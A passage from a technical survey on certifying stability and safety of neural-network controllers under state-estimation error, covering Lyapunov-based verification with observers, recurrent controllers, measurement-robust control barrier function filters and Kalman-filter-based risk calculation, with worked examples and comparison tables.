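x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

The last term subtracts whatever φ outputs when the innovation is zero, so a correct estimate stays correct. The controller network π reads both the estimate and the measurement:

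u = clamp( π(x̂, y) − π(x*, h(x*)) + u* )

Here x* is the target, u* is the command that holds the plant there, and the clamp keeps the command within the actuator's limits. When the plant is at the target and the estimate is correct, the two network terms cancel, so the command is u*.

Yang and colleagues define the error as x̂ − x. With e = x − x̂, as in the earlier sections, substituting y = h(x) and x̂ = x − e gives the closed loop

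x⁺ = f(x, u)
e⁺ = f(x, u) − f(x − e, u) − φ(x − e, h(x) − h(x − e)) + φ(x − e, 0)

The command u also depends only on x and e, so the next pair (x, e) is a fixed function of the current one, and a network verifier can bound it. The error equation contains u, and this coupling prevents a general separation principle for nonlinear plants. It is not a problem here because the proof treats the two equations together.

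For output feedback, Yang and colleagues mainly use the quadratic Lyapunov function

V = zᵀ(εI + RᵀR)z, with z = (x − x*, e)

where ε is a small positive number and training chooses the matrix R. This V is positive everywhere except at the target, whatever R is, so the verifier only has to check that it falls.

### Checking the condition over a box

The proof has to cover the set S of all pairs that lie in a chosen box B and have V < ρ. The verifier accepts only boxes as input, and S usually has curved edges. Yang and colleagues therefore check a condition with two alternatives at every pair in B:

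(V(next pair) ≤ (1 − κ)·V and the next pair lies in B) or V ≥ ρ

where κ is the smallest fraction by which V has to fall. Any pair in S fails the second alternative, so it must satisfy the first. By the argument in the first section, S then lies in the region of attraction.

The second alternative saves a lot of work because the verifier can discard any sub-box where it can show that V is at least ρ throughout, no matter what the controller does there. The sub-boxes around the target are harder to verify because V and its decrease both approach zero there, so even slightly loose bounds are inconclusive. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule so that the verifier tends to cut at the target.

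Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B and then certified the largest level set that fits inside B. Suppose every coordinate of a system shrinks by 10% per step, V is the squared distance from the target, and B is a cube centred on the target. Every trajectory that starts in the cube stays there and converges, and the condition with two alternatives certifies the whole cube. Earlier methods certify only the largest ball that fits inside it. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. Adding the estimation error to the state doubles the number of dimensions, so the loss is greater under output feedback.

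To find the largest ρ, the software starts from an estimate made during training and multiplies or divides it by a fixed factor until it has one value that passes and one that fails. It then bisects the interval between them, which works because a condition that holds for one ρ also holds for every smaller one. The result is the largest ρ that the verifier could prove, which may be below the largest for which the condition holds.

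### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues train the controller, the observer and the Lyapunov function together. Each round has three steps.

1. Sample points on the surface of B, move them by gradient descent to where V is smallest, and set ρ to a multiple of that smallest value.
2. Sample pairs inside B and move them by gradient ascent to where they violate the condition most. Add them to the training set.
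3. Adjust both networks and R to reduce the violations on all the pairs collected so far.

The training loss has three further terms. The first penalises chosen starting pairs that fall outside the certified set, because an almost empty set would satisfy the condition trivially. The second keeps the network weights small, which tightens the verifier's bounds. The third penalises the observer's one-step prediction error. Yang and colleagues found that without this third term, training could easily diverge and leave the observer unstable.

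The starting pairs (x, e) lie on a level set of xᵀSx + eᵀP⁻¹e, where S comes from the linear-quadratic regulator and P is a Kalman filter's steady-state error covariance. Here P only affects the shape of the region and has no role in the proof.

Gradient search takes much less compute than a full verifier but can miss violations, so the proof comes from a single run of alpha-beta-CROWN after training. Under the older condition, which required V to fall throughout B, gradient search always found violations for the quadrotor, whether it used state or output feedback.

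### The pendulum and the quadrotor

Yang and colleagues applied the method to two output-feedback problems. In one, a motor balances a pendulum upright while a sensor measures only its angle. The motor's torque limit is a third of the largest torque gravity exerts. In the other, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to stay one metre above the ground. Its lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays, and the controller gets no direct measurement of height, pitch or speed.

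| | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the pair (x, e) | 4 | 8 |
| Box for the state | angle ±72°, angular speed ±1.26 rad/s | height ±0.1 m, pitch ±36°, vertical speed ±0.2 m/s, pitch rate ±0.63 rad/s |
| Box for the estimation error | ±18°, ±0.31 rad/s | ±0.05 m, ±18°, ±0.1 m/s, ±0.31 rad/s |
| Verification time | 94 seconds | 8.9 hours |

The networks are tiny, with two or three hidden layers of eight neurons each, so the cost comes mainly from the number of variables.

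The certified set lies inside the box, so the quadrotor proof covers only initial height estimates that are accurate to within 5 cm. The controller seems to tolerate larger errors. In one simulation, it steered the quadrotor to the right height even though the initial estimate was off by half a metre. The certified set's small size therefore reflects the limits of the proof at least as much as those of the controller.

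### Training with the verifier's own bounds

Networks trained on counterexamples can satisfy the condition at every tested point and still be slow to verify, because the verifier's bounds over boxes may be loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains networks directly on those bounds. For each box, linear bound propagation gives an upper limit on how much any pair in the box could violate the condition. This limit is differentiable with respect to the network weights, so gradient descent can push it below zero.

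A single bound over all of B would be far too loose to train on, so the method covers B with a list of smaller boxes. After each pass through the list, it splits in two every box that still fails, along the axis that lowers the training loss most. For the lidar quadrotor, the list grew from 44,032 boxes to 20.4 million, of which 94% passed without further splitting. The verifier then continued the branch-and-bound from this list, visiting 2.7 billion boxes before the proof was complete. The proof for the angle-only pendulum required visiting only 134,187 boxes.

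Verifying the lidar quadrotor took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the certified region was 164 times larger than that of Yang and colleagues. The shorter time depends on reusing the list, because the verifier had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided box. Training took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total time still fell from 9.0 hours to 2.8. For the angle-only pendulum, the total time rose from 8.8 to 11.9 minutes, while the certified region roughly doubled in volume. The quadrotor comparison may not be exact, because Shi and colleagues describe a lidar with four rays in their appendix.

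### How much of the box do the proofs certify?

The enlarged region for the lidar quadrotor has a volume of only 0.0000011, in a unit that multiplies metres, radians and speeds across eight dimensions. The search box is small too, with a volume of about 0.001. Dividing the volumes that Shi and colleagues report by those of their search boxes gives the share of each box that the proof certifies:

| System | Variables | Volume of the box | Certified volume | Share |
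|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, true state | 2 | 576 | 457.9 | 80% |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 23.4 | 12.23 | 52% |
| Quadrotor, true state | 6 | 5,429 | 54.39 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 0.000997 | 0.0000011 | 0.11% |

Much of the difference in the last column has causes other than output feedback. Both quadrotor proofs use quadratic Lyapunov functions, whose level sets are ellipsoids. The largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills 8.1% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight. If each certified region were an ellipsoid with the same proportions as its box, it would extend 71% of the way from its center to each face of the box for the true-state quadrotor and 72% for the lidar quadrotor. The two extra dimensions are therefore enough to explain the drop from 1.0% to 0.11%. By the same measure, the 164-fold gain over Yang and colleagues is an increase from 38% to 72%, which makes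 the region 1.9 times as wide in every direction.

The boxes also differ in size. The true-state quadrotor's box allows vertical speeds up to 4 metres per second, while the lidar quadrotor's allows up to 0.2. Over the four variables the tasks share, the lidar box has about 1/3,600 of the true-state box's volume. A result given as a share of the box leaves out this difference, which may partly reflect how much harder output feedback is. The tasks differ too, since the true-state quadrotor must also control its horizontal position and its rotors have a lower thrust limit.

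The two pendulum results are also poorly matched. The true-state box covers almost two full turns in each direction, while the angle-only box covers 126 degrees. The true-state motor in the table can exert 1.02 times gravity's largest torque, and a stronger motor raises the true-state share to 88%. For the angle-only pendulum, Shi and colleagues list a motor limit of one third of gravity's largest torque, but Yang and colleagues pair the same box with a limit of 1.36 times that torque. The higher figure is more plausible, because a motor with the lower limit cannot lift a pendulum at rest more than 19 degrees from upright.

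The published volumes do not establish how much a true-state proof overstates the safe region, because neither paper compares such a proof with a joint proof under the same conditions. A fair test would use the same plant, actuator limits and box of true states for both proofs, and compare the state-feedback region with the states that the joint proof certifies for a given initial estimation error.

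### What sensor noise would change

All these output-feedback proofs assume exact measurements. Yang and colleagues state that only the initial conditions are uncertain, and Shi and colleagues verify the same kind of loop. The estimation error comes only from a possible error in the first estimate, and it then decays.

This assumption makes estimation much easier. Two exact lidar distances determine the quadrotor's height and pitch, and two successive sets of readings give its speeds to a good approximation. If each calculated height could be wrong by 1 cm, a speed calculated from two heights 0.01 seconds apart could be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is 20 times the largest speed error in the box. The proofs do not show that the trained observers would average out such errors.

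With noise, V is no longer certain to fall near the target, as in the first section's example of an imperfect estimate. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a weaker condition for bounded disturbances:

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V + ν

where ν limits how much the disturbance can add in one step. Repeating the inequality shows that V eventually falls to about ν/κ or below. The system converges to a neighbourhood of the target, and the level set V ≤ ρ is invariant if ν/κ is at most ρ. If the noise is so strong that ν/κ exceeds ρ, this argument certifies nothing. Li and colleagues state the result for a controller that reads the true state, but the argument also applies to the pair (x, e) with sensor noise as the disturbance.

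In the one-dimensional example, noise of up to 0.1 changes the error equation to e⁺ = 0.2e − v. The same function V = x² + e² then satisfies V(next) ≤ 0.84V + 0.014, so V settles at 0.0875 or below. This guarantees that the state ends up within 0.30 of the target. The exact worst case is 0.25, so the bound from the joint proof is only slightly loose here.

The neighbourhood can be much larger when V falls slowly. If V falls by 1% per step, the level ν/κ is 100 times what the noise can add in one step. V often falls only slightly per step when the controller runs at a high rate, because the plant moves little between readings.

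Noise also makes verification require more computation, because each noisy reading adds a dimension to the box. The pendulum would need 5 dimensions instead of 4, and the six-ray quadrotor 14 instead of 8. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports that training and verification both become significantly more demanding when V must decrease for every permitted disturbance, even when the true state is available.

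### Controllers with internal memory

A recurrent network gives the controller a memory without a separate observer. The network keeps a hidden state q, updates it from each new measurement, and computes the command from q and the measurement. The hidden state need not estimate anything, so the proof uses the pair (x, q) instead of (x, e). A linear controller with a Luenberger observer is the special case in which q is the estimate x̂.

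Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, certify controllers of the form

q⁺ = A₁q + B₁w + B₂y
u = C₁q + D₁w + D₂y
w = σ(C₂q + D₃y)

where σ applies an activation function such as tanh to every entry. The basic version of their proof assumes a known linear plant with exact outputs y = Cx. Like the neural-observer proof described earlier, it replaces each activation function by a sector condition. After a change of variables, the condition says that the output zᵢ of each activation is no larger in magnitude than its input sᵢ.

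The proof then looks for a quadratic function V of the pair (x, q) and positive weights λᵢ such that

V(next) − r²·V + Σ λᵢ(sᵢ² − zᵢ²) ≤ 0

for all values of x, q and z. The sum is never negative for the real activations, so V shrinks at least by the factor r² per step. If the hidden state starts at zero, it follows that

‖x(k)‖ ≤ √c · rᵏ · ‖x(0)‖

where c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that defines V. This holds from every starting state, so the proof requires no search box.

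For a fixed controller, finding V is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. During training, the network weights are also unknown and multiply the unknown matrix in V, which makes the problem non-convex. Gu and colleagues replace the non-convex condition with a stricter convex one built around the V from the previous round. After each reinforcement-learning update, they solve a semidefinite program to find weights that satisfy this condition and stay close to the updated ones, so every controller that training produces is certified before it runs.

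They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including a pendulum with only its angle measured and a model of the New England power grid. Trajectories converged in all six. Ordinary policy-gradient training, without the stability condition, produced some diverging trajectories in every task except car steering, where the plant is stable without control. Each result comes from three training runs.

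The guarantee is weaker for the pendulum than these results suggest. Gu and colleagues set r = 1 for it, so their theorem shows that V never grows but not that the pendulum converges. In the nonlinear version, they treat the difference between the angle and its sine as an uncertain term within a sector. They justify this sector only for angles up to 1.4 radians, so the guarantee holds only from starting states for which the bound keeps the angle within that range.

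This type of proof depends less on exact measurements. If r is below 1 and the plant is linear, the state stays bounded under bounded sensor noise, and the bound is proportional to the noise. Gu and colleagues do not calculate this bound.

The method's main drawbacks are its computing time and its loose sector condition. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the network's size, and the solver's time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the network can multiply the time by 64. The experiments used 16 activations and 16 hidden-state variables. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the matrix condition for observers is also extremely difficult to solve for large networks. The sector condition, which was also loose for neural observers, can make the test reject a controller that works well.

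*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) extends the approach from stability to performance under disturbances. For a flexible rod on a cart, its controller guarantees an upper limit on the total squared output relative to the total squared disturbance, and it outperformed a linear controller with the same guarantee. Sensor noise could count as a disturbance, but this guarantee, like the H-infinity bound on estimation error, limits the total effect and not the largest single deviation.

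In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) combine recurrent controllers with branch-and-bound. They require that no permitted disturbance or modelling error can take the system out of a level set of V, which gives a hard limit that a performance bound does not provide. Alpha-beta-CROWN checks the known plant and the network directly, so only the modelling error needs a quadratic condition. That error can include an actuator that is slightly stronger or weaker than modelled, the mismatch that destabilised Doyle's example. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a method that replaced every nonlinearity with quadratic conditions.

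The number of memory variables limits this combination. A semidefinite program can handle a pendulum controller with 16 hidden-state variables in a single matrix condition. For the same controller, branch-and-bound would have to search an 18-dimensional box, which has more than twice as many dimensions as the one for the lidar quadrotor, even without counting noise or modelling error.

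## How can a safety filter allow for estimation error?

The proofs in the previous two sections have to cover everything the network might command. A safety filter instead checks each command while the machine runs. It lets the learned controller's command through if it meets a barrier condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. The network can be any size, because nobody has to verify it. The barrier condition depends on the true state, though, and the filter has only the estimate.

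In an earlier example, a drone braked too late for a wall because its safety check used a speed estimate that was 0.4 metres per second too low. A filter that allows for this error brakes 0.5 metres from the wall, just in time. When the estimate is exact, the same filter brakes at 0.72 metres, which is 0.22 metres too early. Every method below is likewise more cautious than necessary when the estimate is accurate, in exchange for safety when it is wrong. The methods differ in how they compute the margin and in what information about the error they require.

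### The measurement-robust condition

Most safety filters assume a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the command enters linearly. The barrier condition ḃ ≥ −αb then becomes

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ 0

F(x) = ∇b(x)·f(x) + αb(x)

G(x) = ∇b(x)·g(x)

F is the margin in the condition when the command is zero, and G gives the effect of each command on b. At every time step, an ordinary filter finds the command closest to π(x̂) that satisfies the inequality at x = x̂. This problem is a quadratic program, which a computer solves in well under a millisecond.

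Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a condition on the estimate that guarantees the inequality at the true state. Suppose the estimate is never more than ε from the true state, and F and G have Lipschitz constants L_F and L_G on the safe set. Then

F(x) ≥ F(x̂) − L_F ε

G(x)u ≥ G(x̂)u − L_G ε ‖u‖

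Adding the two lines shows that the true state satisfies the barrier condition if

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_G‖u‖) ≥ 0

The last term grows with the size of the command because estimation error makes the command's effect on the true state uncertain. The norm in this term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex and fast to solve.

The same term can leave the filter with no acceptable command. The most helpful command of a given size points along G(x̂) and changes the left side by (‖G(x̂)‖ − L_G ε)‖u‖. If ‖G(x̂)‖ exceeds L_G ε, a strong enough command satisfies the condition. Otherwise no command helps, and the condition can hold only if F(x̂) is at least L_F ε.

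The plant ẋ = x + u is similar to the earlier one-dimensional example but in continuous time. With the safe set |x| ≤ 1, b(x) = 1 − x² and α = 1, we get F(x) = 1 − 3x² and G(x) = −2x, with Lipschitz constants of 6 and 2. If ε is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, then ‖G(x̂)‖ is 0.2, below L_G ε = 0.4, and F(x̂) is 0.97, below L_F ε = 1.2. No command satisfies the condition, even though the state is near the middle of the safe set. A command of u = 0 would be safe, because the true state is between −0.1 and 0.3, where F is at least 0.73.

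In this example, the condition can be satisfied at every estimate only for errors up to 0.15. Checking the barrier inequality exactly for every state within ε of the estimate would allow errors up to 0.58. Most of the difference comes from L_F, the steepest slope of F anywhere in the safe set, whereas F is almost flat in the middle.

The measurement-robust condition also requires stronger commands. At the edge, x̂ = 1, an ordinary filter needs a command of size 1, while the measurement-robust condition with ε = 0.1 requires 2.6/1.8 = 1.44. An actuator limited to 1.2 could keep this plant safe if the state were known, but it could not satisfy the condition.

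Dean and colleagues often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition with a large penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the proof no longer guarantees that the command is safe. Their theorem also assumes that the sensors are noise-free and that a single measurement determines the whole state, as a camera image might. It doesn't cover the drone with only a rangefinder, because estimating that drone's velocity requires past readings.

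The derivation also gives a specification for the perception system. A command exists at every estimate if, at every safe state x, the error stays below half the larger of ‖G(x)‖/L_G and F(x)/L_F. The factor of one half is needed because the condition has to hold for every estimate that x could produce. Dean and colleagues suggest collecting more training images of states where this limit is small.

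### Two Segway tests

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. A regression model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, designed for an error of 0.2, kept it inside. The error in that run reached 0.201, slightly more than the proof allows. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between sampled states, which can miss steeper slopes between those samples.

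In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test. An onboard stereo camera estimated the position of a Segway, which drove forward at 1 metre per second and had to stop before the 2-metre mark. They compared the camera with a motion-capture system and chose 0.4 metres as the error bound. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit. The filter ran 250 times per second on the Segway's own computer.

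The experiment shows that the optimisation is fast enough for a real machine, but it is an easy test of the theory. The other three state variables came from wheel encoders and an inertial sensor that Cosner and colleagues considered highly accurate, so the error was almost entirely in position. A Segway responds to torque the same way wherever it is, so an ordinary filter with its limit moved to 1.6 metres should also have handled this error.

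### Pairing the filter with its observer

Agrawal and Panagou's methods cover sensors that measure only part of the state. The methods require known limits on the disturbance and the sensor noise, and an observer with a proven error bound.

One design restricts the estimate to a smaller safe set. If the error is at most M(t) and b has Lipschitz constant L_b, then the true state is safe whenever b(x̂) ≥ L_b M(t). The filter keeps the estimate in this set by enforcing

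d/dt b(x̂) ≥ −α(b(x̂) − L_b M) + L_b Ṁ

It computes the left side from the observer's equation, not the plant's, which removes one of the two causes of failure described earlier.

If M shrinks at a rate of at least α, then αM + Ṁ is never positive, and the simpler condition d/dt b(x̂) ≥ −αb(x̂) is enough. The filter then needs the error bound only at the start, to check that the first estimate is far enough inside the safe set. Agrawal and Panagou connect this to the general rule that observers should converge faster than controllers. Persistent sensor noise eventually rules out this shortcut, because M levels off at a positive value.

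Their other design looks for one command that is safe for every state the observer's estimate allows. It computes a lower limit on F over these states and an interval for each entry of G, then assumes the worst value in each interval. Agrawal and Panagou prove that this optimisation always has a solution if inputs are unlimited and no interval for G contains zero. The second condition means that the estimate must be accurate enough to determine whether increasing each input makes the machine safer or less safe. In the one-dimensional example, this condition fails whenever the estimate is within ε of the middle.

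The flight test described earlier, in which the quadrotor with the ordinary filter hit the barrier, also tested the common-command design. In simulation, the same design steered a planar quadrotor around a round obstacle despite disturbances of up to 2 metres per second squared, position errors of up to 5 cm and pitch errors of up to 5 degrees. On the double integrator, neither design was consistently less cautious than the other.

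### Building a filter without an error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat an estimation error as an error in the command. If the filter computes the command k(x̂) instead of k(x), the plant behaves as if the actuator had added the difference, d. This changes the rate of b by at most ‖G(x)‖‖d‖. They therefore add a margin that depends on G:

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ γ₁‖G(x)‖ + γ₂‖G(x)‖²

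The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ without knowing the size of the error. If ‖d‖ never exceeds γ₁, the original safe set is invariant. For larger command errors, the shortfall in the barrier inequality is at most (‖d‖ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so b can become negative but never falls below

−(‖d‖ − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂)

In the one-dimensional example with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, a command error of up to 1.5 enlarges the guaranteed range from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 1.03, and an error of up to 3 enlarges it to |x| ≤ 1.41. The filter can run without an error bound, but an engineer needs one to calculate the guaranteed range.

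The margin is zero where G is zero, which is where commands have no effect on b. The optimisation therefore has a solution wherever the ordinary one does, as long as inputs are unlimited. Input limits can still make it infeasible.

Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always strengthen the guarantee. They also make the filter's command change more steeply with the estimate, so the same estimation error causes a larger command error. The table applies the method to the one-dimensional plant, with a learned controller that always commands zero.

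| γ₁ = γ₂ | Distance from zero at which the filter starts to act | Steepest slope of the command | Estimation error the theorem covers | Estimation error the loop tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 10.8 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 82.6 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The error covered by the theorem is γ₁ divided by the steepest slope, so it rises and then falls. The loop itself tolerates much more error, because only the command at the edge of the safe set determines whether the state can leave. This tolerance keeps growing in this idealised calculation, where the filter updates continuously. But with a slope of 83, sensor noise of 0.01 can change the command by 0.8, which few real actuators could follow.

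Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor and shifted its estimates so that it always seemed safer than it was. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor even when no estimated state variable was off by more than 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same errors, the robot stayed close to the middle of the corridor instead of following its path.

They also compared their filter with the measurement-robust one on a system that started slightly outside its safe set. Above a certain error, the measurement-robust filter let the state grow without limit, while theirs kept it bounded. Dean and colleagues' theorem does not cover states outside the safe set, so this result does not contradict it.

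A version by Daş and colleagues (2026) adjusts γ₁ and γ₂ while the machine runs. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026), this version too guarantees only a larger safe set once the error exceeds a certain level.

### Respecting input limits

The feasibility proofs so far assume that the filter can command inputs of any size. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* drops this assumption. Its method starts from a small backup set inside the safe set and a simple backup controller that can keep the machine in the backup set within its input limits. For a spacecraft, these could be a region of slow rotation and a controller that damps the rotation.

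At every step, the filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds, starting from the current estimate. It allows a new command only if the simulated trajectory remains safe and ends in the backup set, with enough room for the true trajectory to differ from the simulated one. If the current error is at most δ, the two can be this far apart after τ seconds:

δ e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ)

where L_f and L_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and ū limits the size of the backup command. For linear plants ẋ = Ax + Bu, a tighter bound is δ‖e^(Aτ)‖.

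Different bounds can give very different results. In one simulation, a double integrator has to keep its position between −2 and 2, using commands in the same range. The initial error is up to 0.2, and the filter looks 2 seconds ahead. The linear formula gives a possible separation of 0.48 after 2 seconds. The general formula gives 1.48, which would take up most of the space between the centre and the limit.

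The optimisation can still have no solution, in which case the filter switches to the backup controller. The paper proves that this controller can keep the machine safe from that point on. Neither of the paper's two simulations needed this fallback.

The proof requires a known error bound and a backup controller that tolerates the estimation error inside the backup set. Increasing the controller's gain can make that tolerance harder to achieve because it amplifies the estimation error. The proof does not account for process disturbances such as gusts. In the other simulation, a rotating spacecraft stayed below its speed limit with the new safety filter and exceeded it with the standard backup method. The spacecraft's state estimates came from an extended Kalman filter, for which the paper assumes an exponentially shrinking error bound instead of deriving one.

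### Learned margins

Filters that require one command to be safe for every possible state can get stuck in front of an obstacle. If a robot's sideways position is uncertain, steering left may be right for some of its possible positions and wrong for others. Rober and colleagues address this by taking the worst case of F over the box of possible states, but evaluating G only at the estimate:

min F(s) + G(x̂)u ≥ 0, with the minimum over all states s in the box

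The filter can then commit to one side. The term (G(x) − G(x̂))u remains uncovered and can be negative. After computing a command, the filter can find the worst value of this term over the box. If the condition still holds with that value included, the command is provably safe at that moment. The published results include collision rates but not how often this check succeeds.

The second filter replaces the minimisation with a small neural network that reads the estimate and the error bound and outputs a margin. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case calculation. Training then simulates whole trajectories and reduces the margin wherever the robot would have stayed safe anyway. This filter has no formal guarantee because the network can output too small a margin.

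Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly around an obstacle and stay within limits on its tilt and height. They simulated 1,000 flights with each filter, using a constant, randomly chosen estimation error. The table gives the results for the larger of two noise levels. In a simpler planar test, that level corresponds to position errors of up to 0.3 metres.

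| Filter | Unsafe runs (%) | Safe runs that ran out of time (%) | Average time to goal (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 17.7 | 0 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| Robust barrier function, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Robust barrier function, adapted online | 15.7 | 0 | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| One command for every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 4.68 | 45.28 |
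| Worst case of F only | 0 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 4.56 | 0.57 |

Having no unsafe runs in 1,000 suggests a true rate below about 0.3% for errors of this kind. It doesn't rule out failures under errors chosen to do harm or errors that change during the flight. Rober and colleagues didn't run the measurement-robust filter. They chose the two fixed settings of the robust barrier function themselves. The higher setting cut unsafe runs by more than three quarters, so an even higher one might have done better.

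They then tested the learned margin on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that had to walk past two obstacles. Its onboard position estimate underestimated the distance walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned margin. If the two filters were equally safe, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one. The recorded paths are stronger evidence than the count, because they show that the drift in the position estimate and the added error led to collisions.

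### Barriers on the belief state

Belief barrier functions, which Vahs and colleagues proposed in 2023, apply the barrier condition to the belief state, such as a Kalman filter's estimate and covariance, so the safety filter controls the probability of being unsafe. Suppose the limit is x ≤ 1 and the belief is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. The state is within the limit with 99% probability if

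1 − m − 2.33σ ≥ 0

The left side can serve as the barrier function. With σ = 0.033 from the earlier Kalman filter example, the margin is 0.077, compared with 0.22 for that filter's hard bound.

The smaller margin comes with a weaker guarantee, which requires a correct covariance and applies to each moment separately, not to the whole run. Agrawal and Panagou mention earlier barrier methods for extended Kalman filters with Gaussian noise, one of which bounds the risk over a finite period.

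Sub-Gaussian versions, such as the one by Echigo and colleagues (2026), assume only a sub-Gaussian error rather than a Gaussian error. This means that the error has mean zero and its tails shrink at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with some known σ. Any bounded error with mean zero meets this condition. The probability that a sub-Gaussian error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/(2σ²)), so a 99% margin needs 3.03σ instead of the 2.33σ needed for a Gaussian error.

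### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Must the error bound be known? | Can the optimisation have no solution? | Does the proof cover input limits? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust condition | Yes | Yes, if the error is large | No | Deterministic |
| Smaller safe set for the estimate | Yes, over time | Yes, for some plants | Only if a suitable command exists | Deterministic |
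| Common command for all possible states (Agrawal and Panagou) | Yes, as a set | No, if inputs are unlimited and the signs in G are known | No | Deterministic |
| Robust barrier function | Only to work out the guarantee | No, if inputs are unlimited | Only if a suitable command exists | Deterministic, for a larger set if the error is large |
| Output-feedback backup | Yes | Yes, but the backup controller then takes over | Yes | Deterministic |
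| Worst case of F only | Yes | Yes | Only if a suitable command exists | Deterministic while the check succeeds |
| Learned margin | Yes, as a network input | Yes | No | None |
| Belief barrier function | No, but the error's distribution must be | Yes, if the uncertainty is large | Not in general | Probabilistic |

Only the backup method guarantees a safe command within the machine's limits. It also needs the most preparation, since someone has to find a backup set and a controller that can keep the system inside it. The robust barrier function needs the least information, but its user may not know which set it keeps safe.

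### Are these filters too cautious?

Robust filters are often criticized for keeping a machine safe by stopping it from doing its job, as with the simulated robot that stayed in the middle of its corridor. Cosner and colleagues reply that their margin is proportional to the error bound, so it disappears as estimates become exact. The bound can also vary with the measurement, so a camera's poor accuracy in one area need not restrict the machine elsewhere. The Lipschitz constants are still loose, though, and in the one-dimensional example this looseness reduced the permitted error from 0.58 to 0.15.

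When b has a suitable shape, the backup method reduces this looseness by using the slope of b at the predicted state instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Its margins also shrink during a run as the observer's error bound falls. In a version by Nanayakkara and colleagues, the margin shrinks deeper inside the safe set, where the machine has more time to react, so the filter overrides the learned controller less often but keeps the guarantee at the edge.

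Rober and colleagues go furthest by letting training remove any margin that simulated trajectories didn't need. Compared with taking the worst case of F, this saved only 0.02 seconds per quadrotor flight and cut computing time by three quarters, but it made it impossible to prove a command safe.

No filter can avoid some of this caution. In the earlier example of the drone in a low corridor, a less conservative filter would return a command, but the command could be wrong. The drone needs a better velocity estimate, or a filter that looks far enough ahead to keep it out of the corridor.

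## How can a Kalman filter be included in the proof?

The belief barrier functions in the previous section use a Kalman filter's covariance to check safety one moment at a time. A proof has to cover a period in which both the estimate and the covariance change. If the plant and controller are linear and the noise is Gaussian, an engineer can calculate the distribution of the true state at every step before the machine starts. This calculation no longer works with a neural controller, but the filter's covariance can still be correct, and Paudel and Borquez base their reachability method on that covariance.

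### The linear case

Berg, Abbeel and Goldberg, in *LQG-MP*, used the calculation to compare robot paths by their risk of collision. Take the linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with the controller u = −Kx̂ and a Kalman filter with gain L. The true state and the estimate follow

x⁺ = A x − BK x̂ + w
x̂⁺ = LC x + (A − BK − LC) x̂ + L v

Both right-hand sides are linear, and linear functions of jointly Gaussian quantities are jointly Gaussian. A mean and a covariance therefore describe the pair (x, x̂) completely. If the matrix F holds the coefficients of x and x̂, and N is the covariance of the noise terms, the joint covariance J follows

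J⁺ = F J Fᵀ + N

At the start, the true state is uncertain but the estimate is known. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), the joint covariance J of the state and estimate therefore begins with the initial uncertainty in the state's block and zeros elsewhere. The mean and the state's block of J give the probability of a collision at each step. The probability of a collision anywhere on the path is harder to calculate because deviations at successive steps are correlated, so planners often estimate it by simulation.

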